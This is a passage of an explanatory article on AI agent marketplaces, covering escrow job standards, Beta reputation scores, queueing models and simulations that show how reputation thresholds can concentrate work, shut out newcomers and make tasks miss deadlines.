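# How reputation filters can reduce output and delay work in marketplaces of AI agents

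## Reputation filters and first-come-first-served allocation in agent marketplaces

An open agent marketplace is an online market that AI agents with different owners can join to post tasks, offer services and pay one another. An AI agent here is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step work without a person directing each step. Agents vary in quality, so many marketplaces keep a reputation score for each one, a number that summarizes the agent's past outcomes or ratings and is used to predict how well it will do its next task. A buyer can apply a reputation filter by giving work only to agents above a minimum score, or to the highest-rated agents first.

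One buyer among many can usually choose only reliable agents without leaving everyone worse off. But when most buyers do this, lower-rated agents go unused, tasks queue for the highly rated ones, and newcomers without ratings can't get the work they need to earn them. Fewer tasks may then meet their deadlines than if any free agent could take them. Whether this happens depends mostly on how much spare capacity the good agents have and how much a failure costs, and in some markets the filter gives much better results.

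These markets are new. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large economy of AI agents to emerge without anyone having designed it, and argue for settling its rules early. Some of the infrastructure already exists. Agentverse, a platform developed by Fetch.ai, lets agents find one another, exchange messages and charge for services. Dey and Viradecha (2026) report in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* that more than 36,000 agents had registered there by early 2026. Registering an agent costs its owner little, though, and the count doesn't show how many agents do paid work.

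### The path of a task

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives the most explicit public description of how a task moves from posting to payment. A smart contract (a program on the blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules) tracks each job. The buyer (the "client") posts a description, an expiry time and the address of an evaluator who will judge the result. The client may name a worker (the "provider") at once or open the job to bids. If there is bidding, providers sign price offers off the blockchain, the client picks one, and the contract checks the signature so that the client cannot invent an offer. The client then pays the price into escrow, and the provider does the work and submits a reference to it. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator accepts the work and refunds the client if the evaluator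 rejects it.

Once a job's expiry time passes, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the provider has already submitted work that the evaluator has not yet looked at. The client therefore loses no money on a late job but has no accepted result, and the provider may have worked without pay. The standard is still a draft, although the documentation of *erc8183 0.5.0*, a software library for it, lists a contract on the main network of the Monad blockchain.

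The cryptocurrency exchange OKX runs a marketplace with a similar cycle, opened in beta on June 30, 2026. OKX (2026) describes three roles: User Agents publish tasks and review the results, Agent Service Providers accept jobs and deliver the work, and Evaluator Agents vote on disputes. The vote uses a commit-reveal method, in which evaluators submit sealed votes and reveal them later so that they can't copy each other. Agents negotiate and deliver without step-by-step involvement from their owners. Complex work is paid through escrow and standardised services are paid instantly per call, but both add to the same reputation record. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) quotes the launch announcement as saying that "reputation accumulates in one place". On OpenTask, a smaller marketplace, agents likewise bid, contract, deliver, take payment and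 leave reviews.

### From ratings to a score

Crapis and colleagues left reputation out of their job contract and recommend pairing the contract with a separate draft standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). *ERC-8004* proposes public registries of agents' identities and of the feedback their clients give. In the August 2025 draft, by accepting a task, a provider authorises the client to give feedback on it, which may include a numerical rating. De Rossi and colleagues expect outside services to turn the feedback into scores, each using a formula of its choice.

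A common choice is the Beta formula. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed it in 2002, in *The Beta Reputation System*, and later work added an adjustable starting score:

score = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W)

Here r is the number of successes, s the number of failures, a the agent's starting score, and W the weight of that starting score, measured in tasks. The name comes from the Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about an unknown probability. The score is based on the assumption that the agent has a fixed but unknown probability of success. The distribution for that probability starts with an average of a, and each task's result updates it. The score is the average of the updated distribution.

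An agent with 8 successes and 2 failures has a score of (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75 when W = 2 and a = 0.5. Its raw success rate is 0.80, but the formula pulls this toward the starting score because ten tasks provide little evidence. With 80 successes and 20 failures, the score would be 81/102, or about 0.79.

An agent with no history scores a. If the threshold T is above a, no newcomer passes, and an agent that never fails needs at least W(T − a)/(1 − T) successes to get in. With the same W and a, it needs 3 successes for a threshold of 0.8, 8 for 0.9 and 18 for 0.95. It has to earn these successes on jobs where the filter does not apply. Setting a above T lets newcomers pass, but it also lets a bad agent drop its record, register under a new name and pass.

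Reputation records are also sparse in practice. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, an undated post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the ERC-8004 registries held about 200,000 agents and 194,000 pieces of feedback, an average of less than one piece per agent. The poster's own agent had three identities on three blockchains, each with a separate score, and nothing on the blockchains linked them. The agent count therefore overstates the number of distinct agents, and the unlinked identities suggest how easily an owner can start afresh.

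### Three allocation rules

Three rules for deciding who gets a task recur in the research on this trade-off.

Under a hard threshold, the task goes to the first available agent whose reputation score reaches a minimum. Crapis and colleagues let a client attach an extra contract, a "hook", that runs before each step of a job. One use they suggest is to block the assignment of providers "below a reputation threshold".

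Under highest-rated first, each task goes to the agent with the highest score. In the strict version of the rule, the task waits for that agent even if it is busy, which creates queues. A looser version passes over busy agents. Marketplaces also differ in what they rank by. The builders of QuorixASP, an agent on the OKX marketplace, drew on OKX's agent records and found that they include a rating, sales and reviews, but the menu in OKX's onboarding guide offers users the top providers by sales. Ranking by sales rewards past volume, which is only a loose sign of quality, and it plausibly reinforces itself, because the agents at the top get seen and so sell more.

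Under first-come-first-served allocation, the first agent to claim a task gets it, whatever its reputation. When such a market also places no restriction on who may take a task, it is the laissez-faire case, the baseline for judging a filter. AgentXchange, a small marketplace, comes close to this case because a posted task stays open until some "expert" accepts it, though a buyer can also pick an expert beforehand.

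Suppose a buyer posts one task in a market with three agents. Agent A has a reputation score of 0.95 and is busy. Agent B has a score of 0.75 and is free. Agent C is new, has a score of 0.5, is free and claims the task before B does. Under first-come-first-served, C gets the task. With a minimum score of 0.7, B gets it. Under a strict highest-rated-first rule, the task waits for A, and whether that is wise depends on how soon A finishes and when the task is due.

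### Why marketplaces filter

The economic case for filtering is old. Buyers often cannot judge the quality of work before paying for it, and sometimes not for a while afterwards. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that this ignorance can push good sellers out of a market, which economists call adverse selection.

In a hypothetical market, half the agents do good work, which is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the agent 7 in computing fees. The other half do bad work, which is worth 2 and costs 1. Buyers who can't tell them apart expect an average value of 6, so they will pay at most 6. The good agents would lose money at that price, so they leave. Buyers notice that only bad work remains and cut their offers to 2 or less. The market loses the surplus of 3 that each good job would have created. A reputation score that separates the two groups, even roughly, lets buyers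 pay 8 for good work, which brings the good agents back. In a market like this, the filter adds output because the good agents would leave without it.

Escrow does some of what a reputation filter does. If the evaluator reliably rejects bad work, bad agents earn nothing and have little reason to stay, and a client matched with one loses time but no money. However, evaluators are not always reliable. Crapis and colleagues allow the client to act as evaluator, and a client who could not judge quality in advance may not be much better at judging it on delivery. A subtle error in a data analysis, for example, can stay hidden for months. Reputation is most useful when quality takes a long time to become clear, or when the client doesn't have time for a failed attempt.

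Scores can also mislead because an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones (Baxi, 2026, *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*). The Beta formula counts every success equally, so an agent could collect its eight successes on trivial jobs and then pass a 0.9 threshold for difficult work.

### Measuring the result

Collective welfare is a market-wide measure for comparing the rules. It is the total value of the tasks that agents complete acceptably and on time, minus the costs of doing them and of failures. Payments cancel out because the seller receives what the buyer pays, so a filter that only moves income from one agent to another does not change collective welfare.

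Three outcomes feed into this total, and they can move in different directions: the quality of each finished task, the number of tasks finished, and the on-time share, which is the fraction of tasks finished before their deadline. Suppose buyers post 100 tasks, and the two rules give these results:

| | Threshold | First-come-first-served |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 80 | 95 |
| Finished on time | 60 | 90 |
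| Acceptable, as a share of finished tasks | 95% | 80% |
| Acceptable results | 76 | 76 |
| Acceptable and on time | 57 | 72 |
| Failures (unacceptable results) | 4 | 19 |

The threshold looks better on ratings alone, since 95% of its finished tasks are acceptable, but first-come-first-served produces the same number of acceptable results. If late work has no value, and late tasks are acceptable as often as punctual ones, first-come-first-served delivers 15 more useful results.

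Whether the threshold is better than first-come-first-served then depends on how much damage a failure does, so the same filter on the same agents can be sensible for some kinds of task and a mistake for others. Suppose each useful result adds 10 to collective welfare, the work on each finished task subtracts 2, and each failure subtracts a further h. Collective welfare is 570 − 160 − 4h under the threshold and 720 − 190 − 19h under first-come-first-served, and the two are equal at h = 8. If a failure does damage of 5, as a clumsy product description might, welfare is 390 under the threshold and 435 under first-come-first-served. If it does damage of 20, as a faulty payment script might, welfare is 330 under the threshold and 150 under first-come-first-served.

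Concentration, the degree to which a few agents receive most of the work, needs its own measure. The usual one is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have equal shares and near 1 when one of many agents has all the work. It equals the average gap in task counts between two agents drawn at random (possibly the same agent twice), divided by twice the mean count. For four agents with 25, 10, 5 and 0 tasks, the average gap and the mean are both 10, so the coefficient is 0.5. If one agent did all 40 tasks, the coefficient would be 0.75 in a group of four and 0.99 in a group of a hundred.

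A high Gini coefficient is not a loss in itself, and concentration may even be efficient if the busiest agent is the best and can handle the load. Software agents might normally be able to handle it because, unlike a human freelancer, they can run in many copies at once, but the evidence so far is mixed. Dey and Viradecha found that Agentverse gives each agent it hosts a quota of execution time, measured in seconds, so at least on that platform a popular agent can run out. An owner could presumably pay for more computing time elsewhere, and the case against filters weakens as that gets cheaper.

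### A gated economy and its thresholds

Baxi's proposal, the most fully developed recent one for restricting who may work in an agent economy, uses audits instead of past ratings. Each agent takes three adversarial tests, which measure whether it keeps to its instructions as the prompt gets shorter, whether it resists made-up facts, and whether it changes course under ethical counter-arguments. Each test places the agent in a tier, and its overall tier is the lowest of the three, so strength on one test cannot make up for weakness on another. Agents in higher tiers can take on riskier kinds of work and have a higher limit on the penalties they can have at stake at one time. A newcomer can take the audits on the day it registers, so it doesn't need a work history to get work.

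Baxi multiplies an agent's audited scores by a factor that shrinks exponentially with time since the last audit. At an illustrative rate of 10% a month, an agent that scored 0.9 falls below a threshold of 0.7 after about two and a half months and must retake the tests to keep its tier. Baxi acknowledges that the audits require a lot of computation. If audits are late, capable agents drop out of the upper tiers even though their performance hasn't declined.

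Baxi also concedes, in a short passage on limitations, that thresholds set too low undermine safety, while a threshold set too high "restricts economic activity". The paper doesn't estimate how much activity would be lost, and its formulas can't be used to calculate this as they stand. No simulation or pilot has tested the design yet. Baxi measures aggregate safety as the average robustness of the agents, weighted by how much each has at stake. This measure has no term for tasks that nobody does, so raising the thresholds can only improve it. The formula for an agent's profit divides all the demand in a tier among the agents who qualify. With 100 tasks, each agent does 5 if 20 qualify and 50 if only 2 do. The formula sets no limit on how many tasks one agent can finish or how long a buyer has to wait.

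## A worked example with ten agents, a reputation threshold and a deadline

In this invented market, ten agents each finish one task an hour. Three are trusted agents, which succeed on 95% of their tasks, and seven are ordinary agents, which succeed on 80%. Buyers post six tasks an hour, and each task is due three hours after posting.

Every agent has done 100 tasks, with results that match its true success rate. The Beta formula with W = 2 and a = 0.5 gives the trusted agents a score of 96/102, or 0.94, and the ordinary agents a score of 81/102, or 0.79. A threshold of 0.8 therefore admits only the three trusted agents.

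### Capacity

Under first-come-first-served, the ten agents have more than enough capacity to handle six tasks an hour. If each agent is equally likely to claim a task, the average success rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845, so the market produces 6 × 0.845 = 5.07 good results and 0.93 failures an hour.

The threshold leaves three agents, which can produce at most 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 good results an hour. The success rate per finished task rises from 84.5% to 95%, but the number of good results falls by 44%.

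The trusted agents can now do only half the tasks. If they work through the queue in order, the backlog grows by three tasks an hour. After t hours it holds 3t tasks, which take the three agents t hours to clear. A task posted at the end of the second hour waits two hours, takes one hour to do, and finishes exactly on its deadline. Every task posted after that is late. Over the first day buyers post 144 tasks and get 12 back on time, of which about 11 are good. First-come-first-served would have given them about 122 good results.

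The market can recover 2.85 good results an hour by dropping any task that has less than an hour left, or by serving the newest task first. Dropping tasks at expiry, when ERC-8183 makes a refund available, doesn't work here because the agents would start each task just before it expired and finish it about an hour late.

If six tasks an hour keep coming, a longer deadline only delays the point at which tasks start to miss it, but it helps a great deal if demand pauses. Suppose buyers post six tasks an hour for eight hours and then stop until the next day. The trusted agents need 16 hours to do the 48 tasks, and the last buyer waits nine hours in all. With a deadline of nine hours or more, the filter delivers 45.6 good results a day and first-come-first-served delivers 40.6, so the threshold is the better rule for this kind of overnight work.

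### Delay before overload

The filter can make work late even when the trusted agents have enough capacity on average, because real tasks arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of this, the M/M/1 queue, tasks arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and a single agent with exponentially distributed working times can finish an average of μ an hour. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests to language-model servers, uses this model to show that waiting time rises non-linearly with utilization, the ratio λ/μ.

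For a deadline of d hours, the on-time share is

on-time share = 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)d)

Myers derives this in *CS 547 Lecture 13*. A task that finds n others ahead of it must wait for n + 1 working times, including its own, and the chance that these fit within d hours follows from the Poisson distribution. Myers differentiates this to get a density, averages it over every possible n, weighted by how often a new task finds that many ahead, and integrates the result. The sum simplifies to an exponential distribution with rate μ − λ. This rate is the agent's spare capacity, and it determines how likely a task is to be late.

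With μ = 1 and d = 3, the formula gives:

| Tasks arriving per hour (λ) | Average time from posting to completion | On-time share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 78% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 hours | 59% |
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 26% |

The agent in the last row has enough capacity for all its work but still delivers about three-quarters of its tasks late. Even an agent with no queue would deliver 5% of its tasks late, because some tasks take more than three hours by themselves.

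These figures depend on how much working times vary. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) lists ways in which AI services break the model's assumptions: working times don't follow the exponential distribution, requests come in bursts, and one processor handles several requests at once. The paper gives a more general formula in which the average wait is proportional to 1 + C², where C is the standard deviation of working times divided by their mean. At λ = 0.9, the average wait before work starts is 9 hours in the M/M/1 queue, where C = 1. It falls to 4.5 hours if every task takes exactly an hour, and rises to 22.5 hours if C = 2. Waits tend toward the upper end of this range for language models that write answers of very different lengths.

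Sharing a queue gets more tasks done on time. If the three trusted agents share one queue, and 2.7 tasks arrive each hour so that each agent is again busy 90% of the time, the multi-agent version of the model gives an on-time share of 53%, which is still poor but about twice the single agent's 26%. The ten agents under first-come-first-served, sharing six tasks an hour, finish about 95% on time, practically the best possible with these working times. If they each kept a separate queue, with tasks split among them at random, the share would be 70%. First-come-first-served therefore works well partly because no task waits while any agent is free.

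### A newcomer at the threshold

An eleventh agent now joins the market. It has no record, so its score is 0.5. The threshold of 0.8 admits an agent with r successes and s failures when

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2) ≥ 0.8, which simplifies to r ≥ 4s + 3.

A newcomer with no failures needs three successes to pass the filter. One failure raises the requirement to seven, and each further failure adds four. The newcomer gets no tasks under the filter, so it can't earn its first success. The ordinary agents are stuck as well. Each has 80 successes and 20 failures and would need three more successes in a row to pass, but its score can't change while it gets no work.

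The pool of trusted agents can then only shrink. If one owner retires an agent, the maximum falls from 2.85 to 1.9 good results an hour, and no outsider can replace it. Late work could shrink the pool further if buyers rate it lower.

The starting score is also too low for this market. If newcomers come from the same mix as the existing agents, an untried one succeeds 84.5% of the time on average, more often than a known ordinary agent. But raising the starting score would also let bad agents back in under new names.

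Giving a newcomer three trial tasks that a trusted agent would otherwise do loses only 3 × (0.95 − 0.845), or about 0.3 good results. When the trusted agents are overloaded, the trials lose no good results because those tasks would have been late anyway, although any failures still do damage. A newcomer that succeeds 95% of the time passes all three trials with probability 0.86 and then adds 0.95 good results an hour. *Matching while Learning* (Johari, Kamble and Kanoria, 2016) studies this choice on a platform where workers arrive, do a limited number of jobs and leave. In its model, the platform should price each type of job by its scarcity and use these prices to decide how much to learn about each new worker before assigning it the jobs that suit it best.

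In live agent markets, a new provider's entry can depend on who its customers are. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a score based on payment records from x402, a system through which agents pay for online services, and test it on 66 million payments to about 50,000 providers. A buyer's score for an unfamiliar provider comes from other buyers who have paid that provider and who share a supplier with the buyer. This makes the score costly to fake, but a new provider stays unrated for a given buyer until one of these connected buyers tries it. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorizing payments in open AI markets, lets a trusted party grant a new provider a limited amount of initial trust in return for a non-refundable fee of the same size. An owner who registers a hundred fake agents must then pay a hundred fees, but an honest newcomer has to pay as well.

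### When the filter wins

Without delays, the filter produces more good results than first-come-first-served when demand is low. Up to three tasks an hour, the trusted agents can do every task, and they average 0.95 good results per task, compared with 0.845 under first-come-first-served. Above three tasks an hour, the filter still produces only 2.85 good results an hour, while first-come-first-served produces another 0.845 for each additional task. The two methods produce equal numbers of good results at λ = 2.85/0.845, or about 3.37 tasks an hour.

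Random delays lower this point. When 2.7 tasks arrive an hour, the trusted agents finish only 53% of them on time, so the filter gives about 1.4 good, on-time results an hour, compared with about 2.2 for first-come-first-served. With the three-hour deadline and the random working times used above, the filter gives more good, on-time results only when fewer than about 2.2 tasks arrive an hour, which keeps the trusted agents busy less than three-quarters of the time.

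The other way for the filter to win is for failures to be expensive. Let a success be worth 1 and a failure cost c, and suppose that the market drops hopeless tasks, so that the trusted agents' work is punctual. At six tasks an hour, and again leaving random delays aside, first-come-first-served is worth 5.07 − 0.93c and the filter is worth 2.85 − 0.15c. The filter wins when 0.78c is greater than 2.22, which means that a failure must cost more than about 2.85 times the value of a success. (That this equals the filter's hourly output is a coincidence.)

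A poor summary causes a far smaller loss than this. A program that deletes a customer's records can cause a loss a hundred times the value of a correct program, and in that case the filter is clearly better even though it leaves half the tasks undone.

This calculation leaves out the cost of doing the work, which is part of collective welfare. If each finished task costs 0.2 in computing fees, the fees come to 1.2 an hour under first-come-first-served and 0.6 under the filter, and the break-even failure cost falls to about 2.1. If computing is instead free but each task that nobody does costs its buyer 0.1, the break-even failure cost rises to about 3.2.

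Both conditions move when the mix of agents or the accuracy of the scores changes. Each row below changes one assumption and ignores delay.

| Assumption changed | Filter wins below this many tasks an hour | Filter wins, at six tasks an hour, if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 2.85 × a success |
| Ordinary agents succeed 50% of the time | 4.49 | 0.47 × |
| Five trusted and five ordinary agents | 5.43 | 1.00 × |
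| One of the three admitted agents is really an ordinary one | 3.20 | 3.76 × |
| Scores are unrelated to quality | never | 5.45 × |

When failures do damage, a wider gap in quality between trusted and ordinary agents strengthens the case for the filter more than any other change in the table. If ordinary agents succeed 50% of the time, the filter still produces fewer good results at six tasks an hour (2.85 against 3.81 without it), but even mild damage from failures justifies it. Having two more trusted agents also helps a lot, because the filter then discards less capacity.

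In the last row, the filter picks three agents at random, so it doesn't improve the success rate. It does better than no filter when the failure cost is above 5.45, but only because the average task then does more harm than good and the filtered market does fewer tasks.

### How well scores predict quality

The example gave every agent a record that matched its true success rate exactly, but real records vary by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 46% chance of getting 81 or more successes in 100 tasks, which is enough to pass the 0.8 threshold. A threshold of 0.9 separates the two groups far better. After 100 tasks, about 97% of agents with a true success rate of 95% would pass it, compared with only about 0.2% of those with a rate of 80%. But a newcomer would need eight straight successes to pass the higher threshold.

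Most agents in open registries have far fewer than 100 ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains up to May 2026. Agents with at least one rating had an average of 2.0 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. If each of the ten agents in the example had four honest ratings, an agent would need to have succeeded all four times to pass the 0.8 threshold. About 81% of trusted-quality agents and 41% of ordinary ones would pass. On average, the filter would admit 5.3 of the ten agents, and their average success rate would be 87%, two and a half percentage points higher than without the filter.

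Actual ratings are less reliable than the honest ones in this example. Xiong and colleagues found that reviewers used incompatible scales, sometimes under the same label, and rarely tied a rating to a verifiable job. When the researchers removed ratings from what appeared to be coordinated fake accounts, 16% to 87% of rated agents, depending on the blockchain, had no valid rating left. A filter that used the raw scores would produce results close to those in the table's last row, or worse if bad agents are the ones that buy ratings.

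A simple threshold ignores the number of ratings behind a score, which is useful information. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. In the ten-agent market, an agent with three successes and no failures scores exactly 0.8, and so does one with 83 successes and 20 failures. The second is almost certainly an ordinary agent. If newcomers come from the same mix, the first has about a 42% chance of being a 95% agent, so it is the better choice for the next task. A buyer might want neither for a task where failure would be disastrous.

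Ramji and colleagues report that their best score ranked a buyer's next new provider first for 23.6% of buyers, against 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. This shows that the score predicts what buyers choose, but not whether the work was good, which matters more for a reputation filter.

### Failed tasks that come back, and ranking in place of exclusion

The example has so far assumed that failed tasks are lost, but in many markets the buyer posts them again, which adds to the load. De Véricourt and Zhou (2004) modelled this for call centres in *Managing Response Time in a Call Routing Problem with Service Failure*, after a European telecoms company found that customers needed to speak to more than three employees on average to solve a problem. A group of workers can keep up only if new tasks arrive more slowly than the group can complete them successfully, a rate found by multiplying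 each worker's speed by its success rate and adding the results. That limit is 8.45 tasks an hour for all ten agents and 2.85 for the trusted three. Under first-come-first-served, six new tasks an hour lead to 7.1 attempts an hour, and the agents eventually complete all six. So if buyers can spot failures quickly and the deadline allows a second try, the ordinary agents' lower success rate means some extra time and computing but few lost results.

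De Véricourt and Zhou warn that sending calls only to the workers with the highest success rate can make waits "excessively long". They propose instead ranking workers by speed times success rate and sending each call to the highest-ranked one who is free. Holding some calls back until a better worker became free added little to the benefit of ranking in nearly all of their 54 test cases.

In the ten-agent market every agent is equally fast, so the rule means giving each task to the highest-rated free agent. At six tasks an hour, the trusted agents do up to three and the ordinary agents do the rest, for up to 2.85 + 3 × 0.80 = 5.25 good results, slightly more than first-come-first-served. The threshold does better than this rule only if a failure does more than four times as much harm as a success does good, because up to that point a task given to an ordinary agent is still worth doing on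 average. Ranking helps the newcomer less, because its score of 0.5 puts it last in line and it gets work only when the other ten are all busy.

The ranking can reverse when better agents are slower, which is plausible for language models. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) models how longer reasoning makes answers more accurate but also lengthens the queue. If the trusted agents took two hours per task, the marketplace would produce at most 1.43 good results an hour with the threshold in place. De Véricourt and Zhou's ranking, which multiplies speed by success rate, would then put the ordinary agents first, at 0.80 against 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for the trusted agents. That ranking makes sense only where a failure does no harm beyond requiring another attempt.

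Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues measured the trade-off in *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers* (2012), using a year of call records from a financial firm. They took success rates and speeds for 228 employees from the records, sorted the employees into 20 groups, and simulated several call-routing rules with staff busy about 90% of the time.

| Rule | Calls resolved | Average wait |
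|---|---|---|
| Each call waits for its assigned group, chosen to maximize the share of calls resolved | 90.6% | 7.2 minutes |
| As above, but a call goes to a free employee elsewhere once its queue passes a very low limit | 88.6% | about 18 seconds |
| Each call goes to the free employee with the highest speed times success rate | 86.6% | 3.6 seconds |

Waiting for the best match gained four percentage points but made the wait about 120 times longer. The middle rule gained half as much, with a wait of 18 seconds. None of these rules is best for everyone, since a bank customer may well prefer seven minutes on hold to a second call.

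### Trusted agents that can add capacity

The assumption least favorable to the filter is that each trusted agent can do only one task at a time. An AI agent's owner can often run more copies of it. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes a controller that chooses how many copies of a model to run to meet a response-time target. Capacity is still limited at any given moment, so *IEMAS* (2026), a system for routing tasks among language-model agents, limits how many tasks each agent can handle at once.

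If each trusted agent can run two tasks at once without slowing down, the three of them can finish six tasks an hour, exactly as many as arrive. That would be enough if tasks came at perfectly regular intervals, but because arrivals and working times are random, the queue has no stable length and waits keep growing.

With three tasks each, the trusted agents can finish nine an hour. About 95% of tasks are then on time, and the filter delivers 5.4 good, on-time results an hour. First-come-first-served delivers 5.0, even if it also uses the extra capacity. The filter now does better at any failure cost. Three agents do all the work, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.7 for the distribution of work.

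## Simulated crowd work in which highly rated workers miss deadlines

In the ten-agent market, the filter reduced output because the trusted agents had too little capacity. A filter can also reduce output when good workers have spare capacity, if buyers keep choosing the same few of them. This argument comes from simulations of crowd work, in which "requesters" post large numbers of small jobs for online workers. Han Yu developed it in several conference papers and a doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016). The simulated requesters and workers are simple programs that follow fixed rules.

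### A market with queues

In Yu's simulation, each worker has a queue and can finish only a limited number of tasks per time step. Most earlier research on reputation among software agents assumed that a worker could take on any number of tasks without slowing down. Requesters choose workers by reputation score. A task earns its requester g if the result is acceptable and arrives by the deadline, and nothing otherwise. The requester pays c for every task it assigns.

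Yu defines social welfare in time step t as

U(t) = sum over all workers of [g(t) × μ(t) − c × A(t)]

Here μ(t) is the number of tasks a worker finishes in that step, A(t) is the number of new tasks it receives, and g(t) equals g for acceptable results delivered on time and 0 for all others. Time-averaged social welfare is the limit of [U(0) + … + U(T − 1)] / T as the number of steps T grows.

This is close to collective welfare but differs in two ways. First, c is the worker's pay in Yu's experiments, and pay would cancel out of collective welfare. Second, a bad result costs the requester only c, however much harm it might do in practice.

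After each task, the requester rates the worker positively if the result is acceptable and on time, and negatively if it is late, whatever its quality. The Beta formula, with W = 2 and a = 0.5, turns the ratings into a score.

### How congestion lowers a good worker's rating

Suppose a worker has nine successes and one failure, for a score of 10/12, or 0.83. Because of this high score, requesters send it more work than it can finish, and its queue grows until new tasks wait past their deadlines. The worker still produces good results, but 20 late ones in a row cut its score to 10/32, or 0.31. Requesters then switch to the next-best worker, whose queue also starts to grow. The first worker clears its backlog but keeps its low score. If the threshold is 0.6, it needs 23 on-time successes in a row to qualify again, and it can get them only from requesters who try workers at random. Yu calls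 this the reputation damage problem.

Yu first shows the cycle in a simulation with 1,000 requesters and 200 workers. Half the workers do good work 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. In each step, every requester chooses one worker, with an 85% chance of choosing the highest-scored worker it knows and a 15% chance of choosing at random. A worker can serve at most ten requests, and each request is due within three steps. Assuming the limit of ten applies to each step, the 100 good workers could have handled all 1,000 requests if the requesters had spread them evenly. Instead, the scores of the good workers that Yu tracked hovered around 0.53, although their true success rate was 0.9. When workers discarded expired tasks and told the requesters at once, the average fell to 0.43 because the bad ratings arrived sooner.

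Congestion probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Yu averages the scores that individual requesters hold, and the Beta formula pulls scores based on few results toward 0.5. If a worker is never late and produces good results 90% of the time, a requester with only one result from it would score it at 0.63 on average.

A later simulation in the thesis gives clearer evidence, because it shows a swing in score too wide for the formula's pull toward 0.5 to produce. Yu followed one 90% worker for 500 steps. Its score reached about 0.8 within 15 steps, and it received a flood of requests. It worked through the backlog until about step 270, mostly producing good results too late, and its score fell to about 0.1. A few requesters rediscovered it by chance over the next 30 steps, and the cycle began again.

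Yu concludes that such a score reflects the requesters' combined choices as well as the worker's conduct, which makes it less useful to the next requester. In *A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents*, Yu, Miao and colleagues therefore aim to keep factors outside a worker's control from affecting its score. A low score is still useful while the queue is long, because a new task would probably be late. But it misleads requesters about the worker's skill and, once the queue clears, about delay too.

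### Weighing reputation against queue length

Yu's main remedy, SWORD, is a program that a platform runs to assign tasks on behalf of all requesters. For each worker it calculates

desirability = θ − Q − V[(1 − τ)g + c]

where Q is the worker's current queue, τ is its reputation score and θ is a target queue length. The target is θ = Nμmax + Vgτmax, where μmax is the most tasks the worker can finish in a step and τmax is its highest recent score. The platform sets the weights N and V, and a larger V gives reputation more influence.

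SWORD goes through the workers in order of desirability until the tasks run out. It gives each worker whose desirability is positive and whose score meets the requester's minimum up to the number of tasks the worker can finish in one step. It also spends a fixed share of its time assigning tasks at random, to learn about unfamiliar workers. In the version that Yu, Shen and colleagues describe in *A Reputation-aware Decision-making Approach for Improving the Efficiency of Crowdsourcing Systems*, SWORD fills each queue to its target length and hands out any remaining tasks at random, with better odds for workers with higher scores.

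Yu's main experiment uses N = 1, V = 2, g = 1 and c = 0.2. With these settings, a worker with a steady score of 0.9 that finishes five tasks a step has a target queue of 6.8. Its desirability falls from 6.2 when idle to −0.8 when seven tasks are waiting, at which point it gets no new tasks until the queue shortens.

Yu shows that SWORD's welfare falls below the optimum by at most B/V, where B is a constant that depends on the workers' capacities. Raising V tightens this bound but also allows longer queues, up to (N + 1)μmax + Vgτmax tasks. For the same worker, this limit is 11.8 tasks at V = 2, or a little over two steps of work. At V = 70 the limit is 73 tasks, which would take more than 14 steps, longer than the deadline in the main experiment. Yu notes that raising V stops helping once queues are long enough to make tasks late.

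SWORD needs a central operator. For markets without one, Yu proposes DRAFT, which each worker runs for itself. The worker calculates an availability score for each type of task:

availability = V × τ × G − Q

G is the payoff for a successful task of that type, and Q is the number of such tasks already waiting. The worker divides the result by the effort per task, ranks the types, and accepts requests for those with positive results until its capacity for the step is full. It refuses the rest immediately so that requesters can look elsewhere. If V = 10 and G = 5, a worker with a score of 0.9 stops accepting that type of task when 45 are waiting.

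### Reputation rules against first-come-first-served

Yu modelled the main experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site where workers choose their own tasks. The simulation has 50 requesters and 1,000 workers. Each requester posts a group of about 40 tasks, due within 14 steps, and posts the next group only when the last one is complete or has expired. The workers are of four types, and the better types are slower. The last column follows from Yu's values for g and c, assuming the work is on time.

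| Worker type | Acceptable results | Tasks per step | Average welfare per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 5 | 0.7 |
| Moderately honest | 70% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Moderately malicious | 30% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Malicious | 10% | 20 | −0.1 |

Yu varied the combined share of the two honest types from 10% to 100% and ran each mix ten times, for 1,000 steps per run. The experiment compares SWORD with first-come-first-served and three reputation rules adapted from earlier research. SWORD and the three reputation rules apply a threshold of 0.6. The Beta rule spreads tasks over workers the requester knows to be above the threshold, and tries little-known workers 10% of the time. The familiarity rule favors workers the requester already knows well. The change-tracking rule tries other workers mainly when the behavior of known ones seems to be changing.

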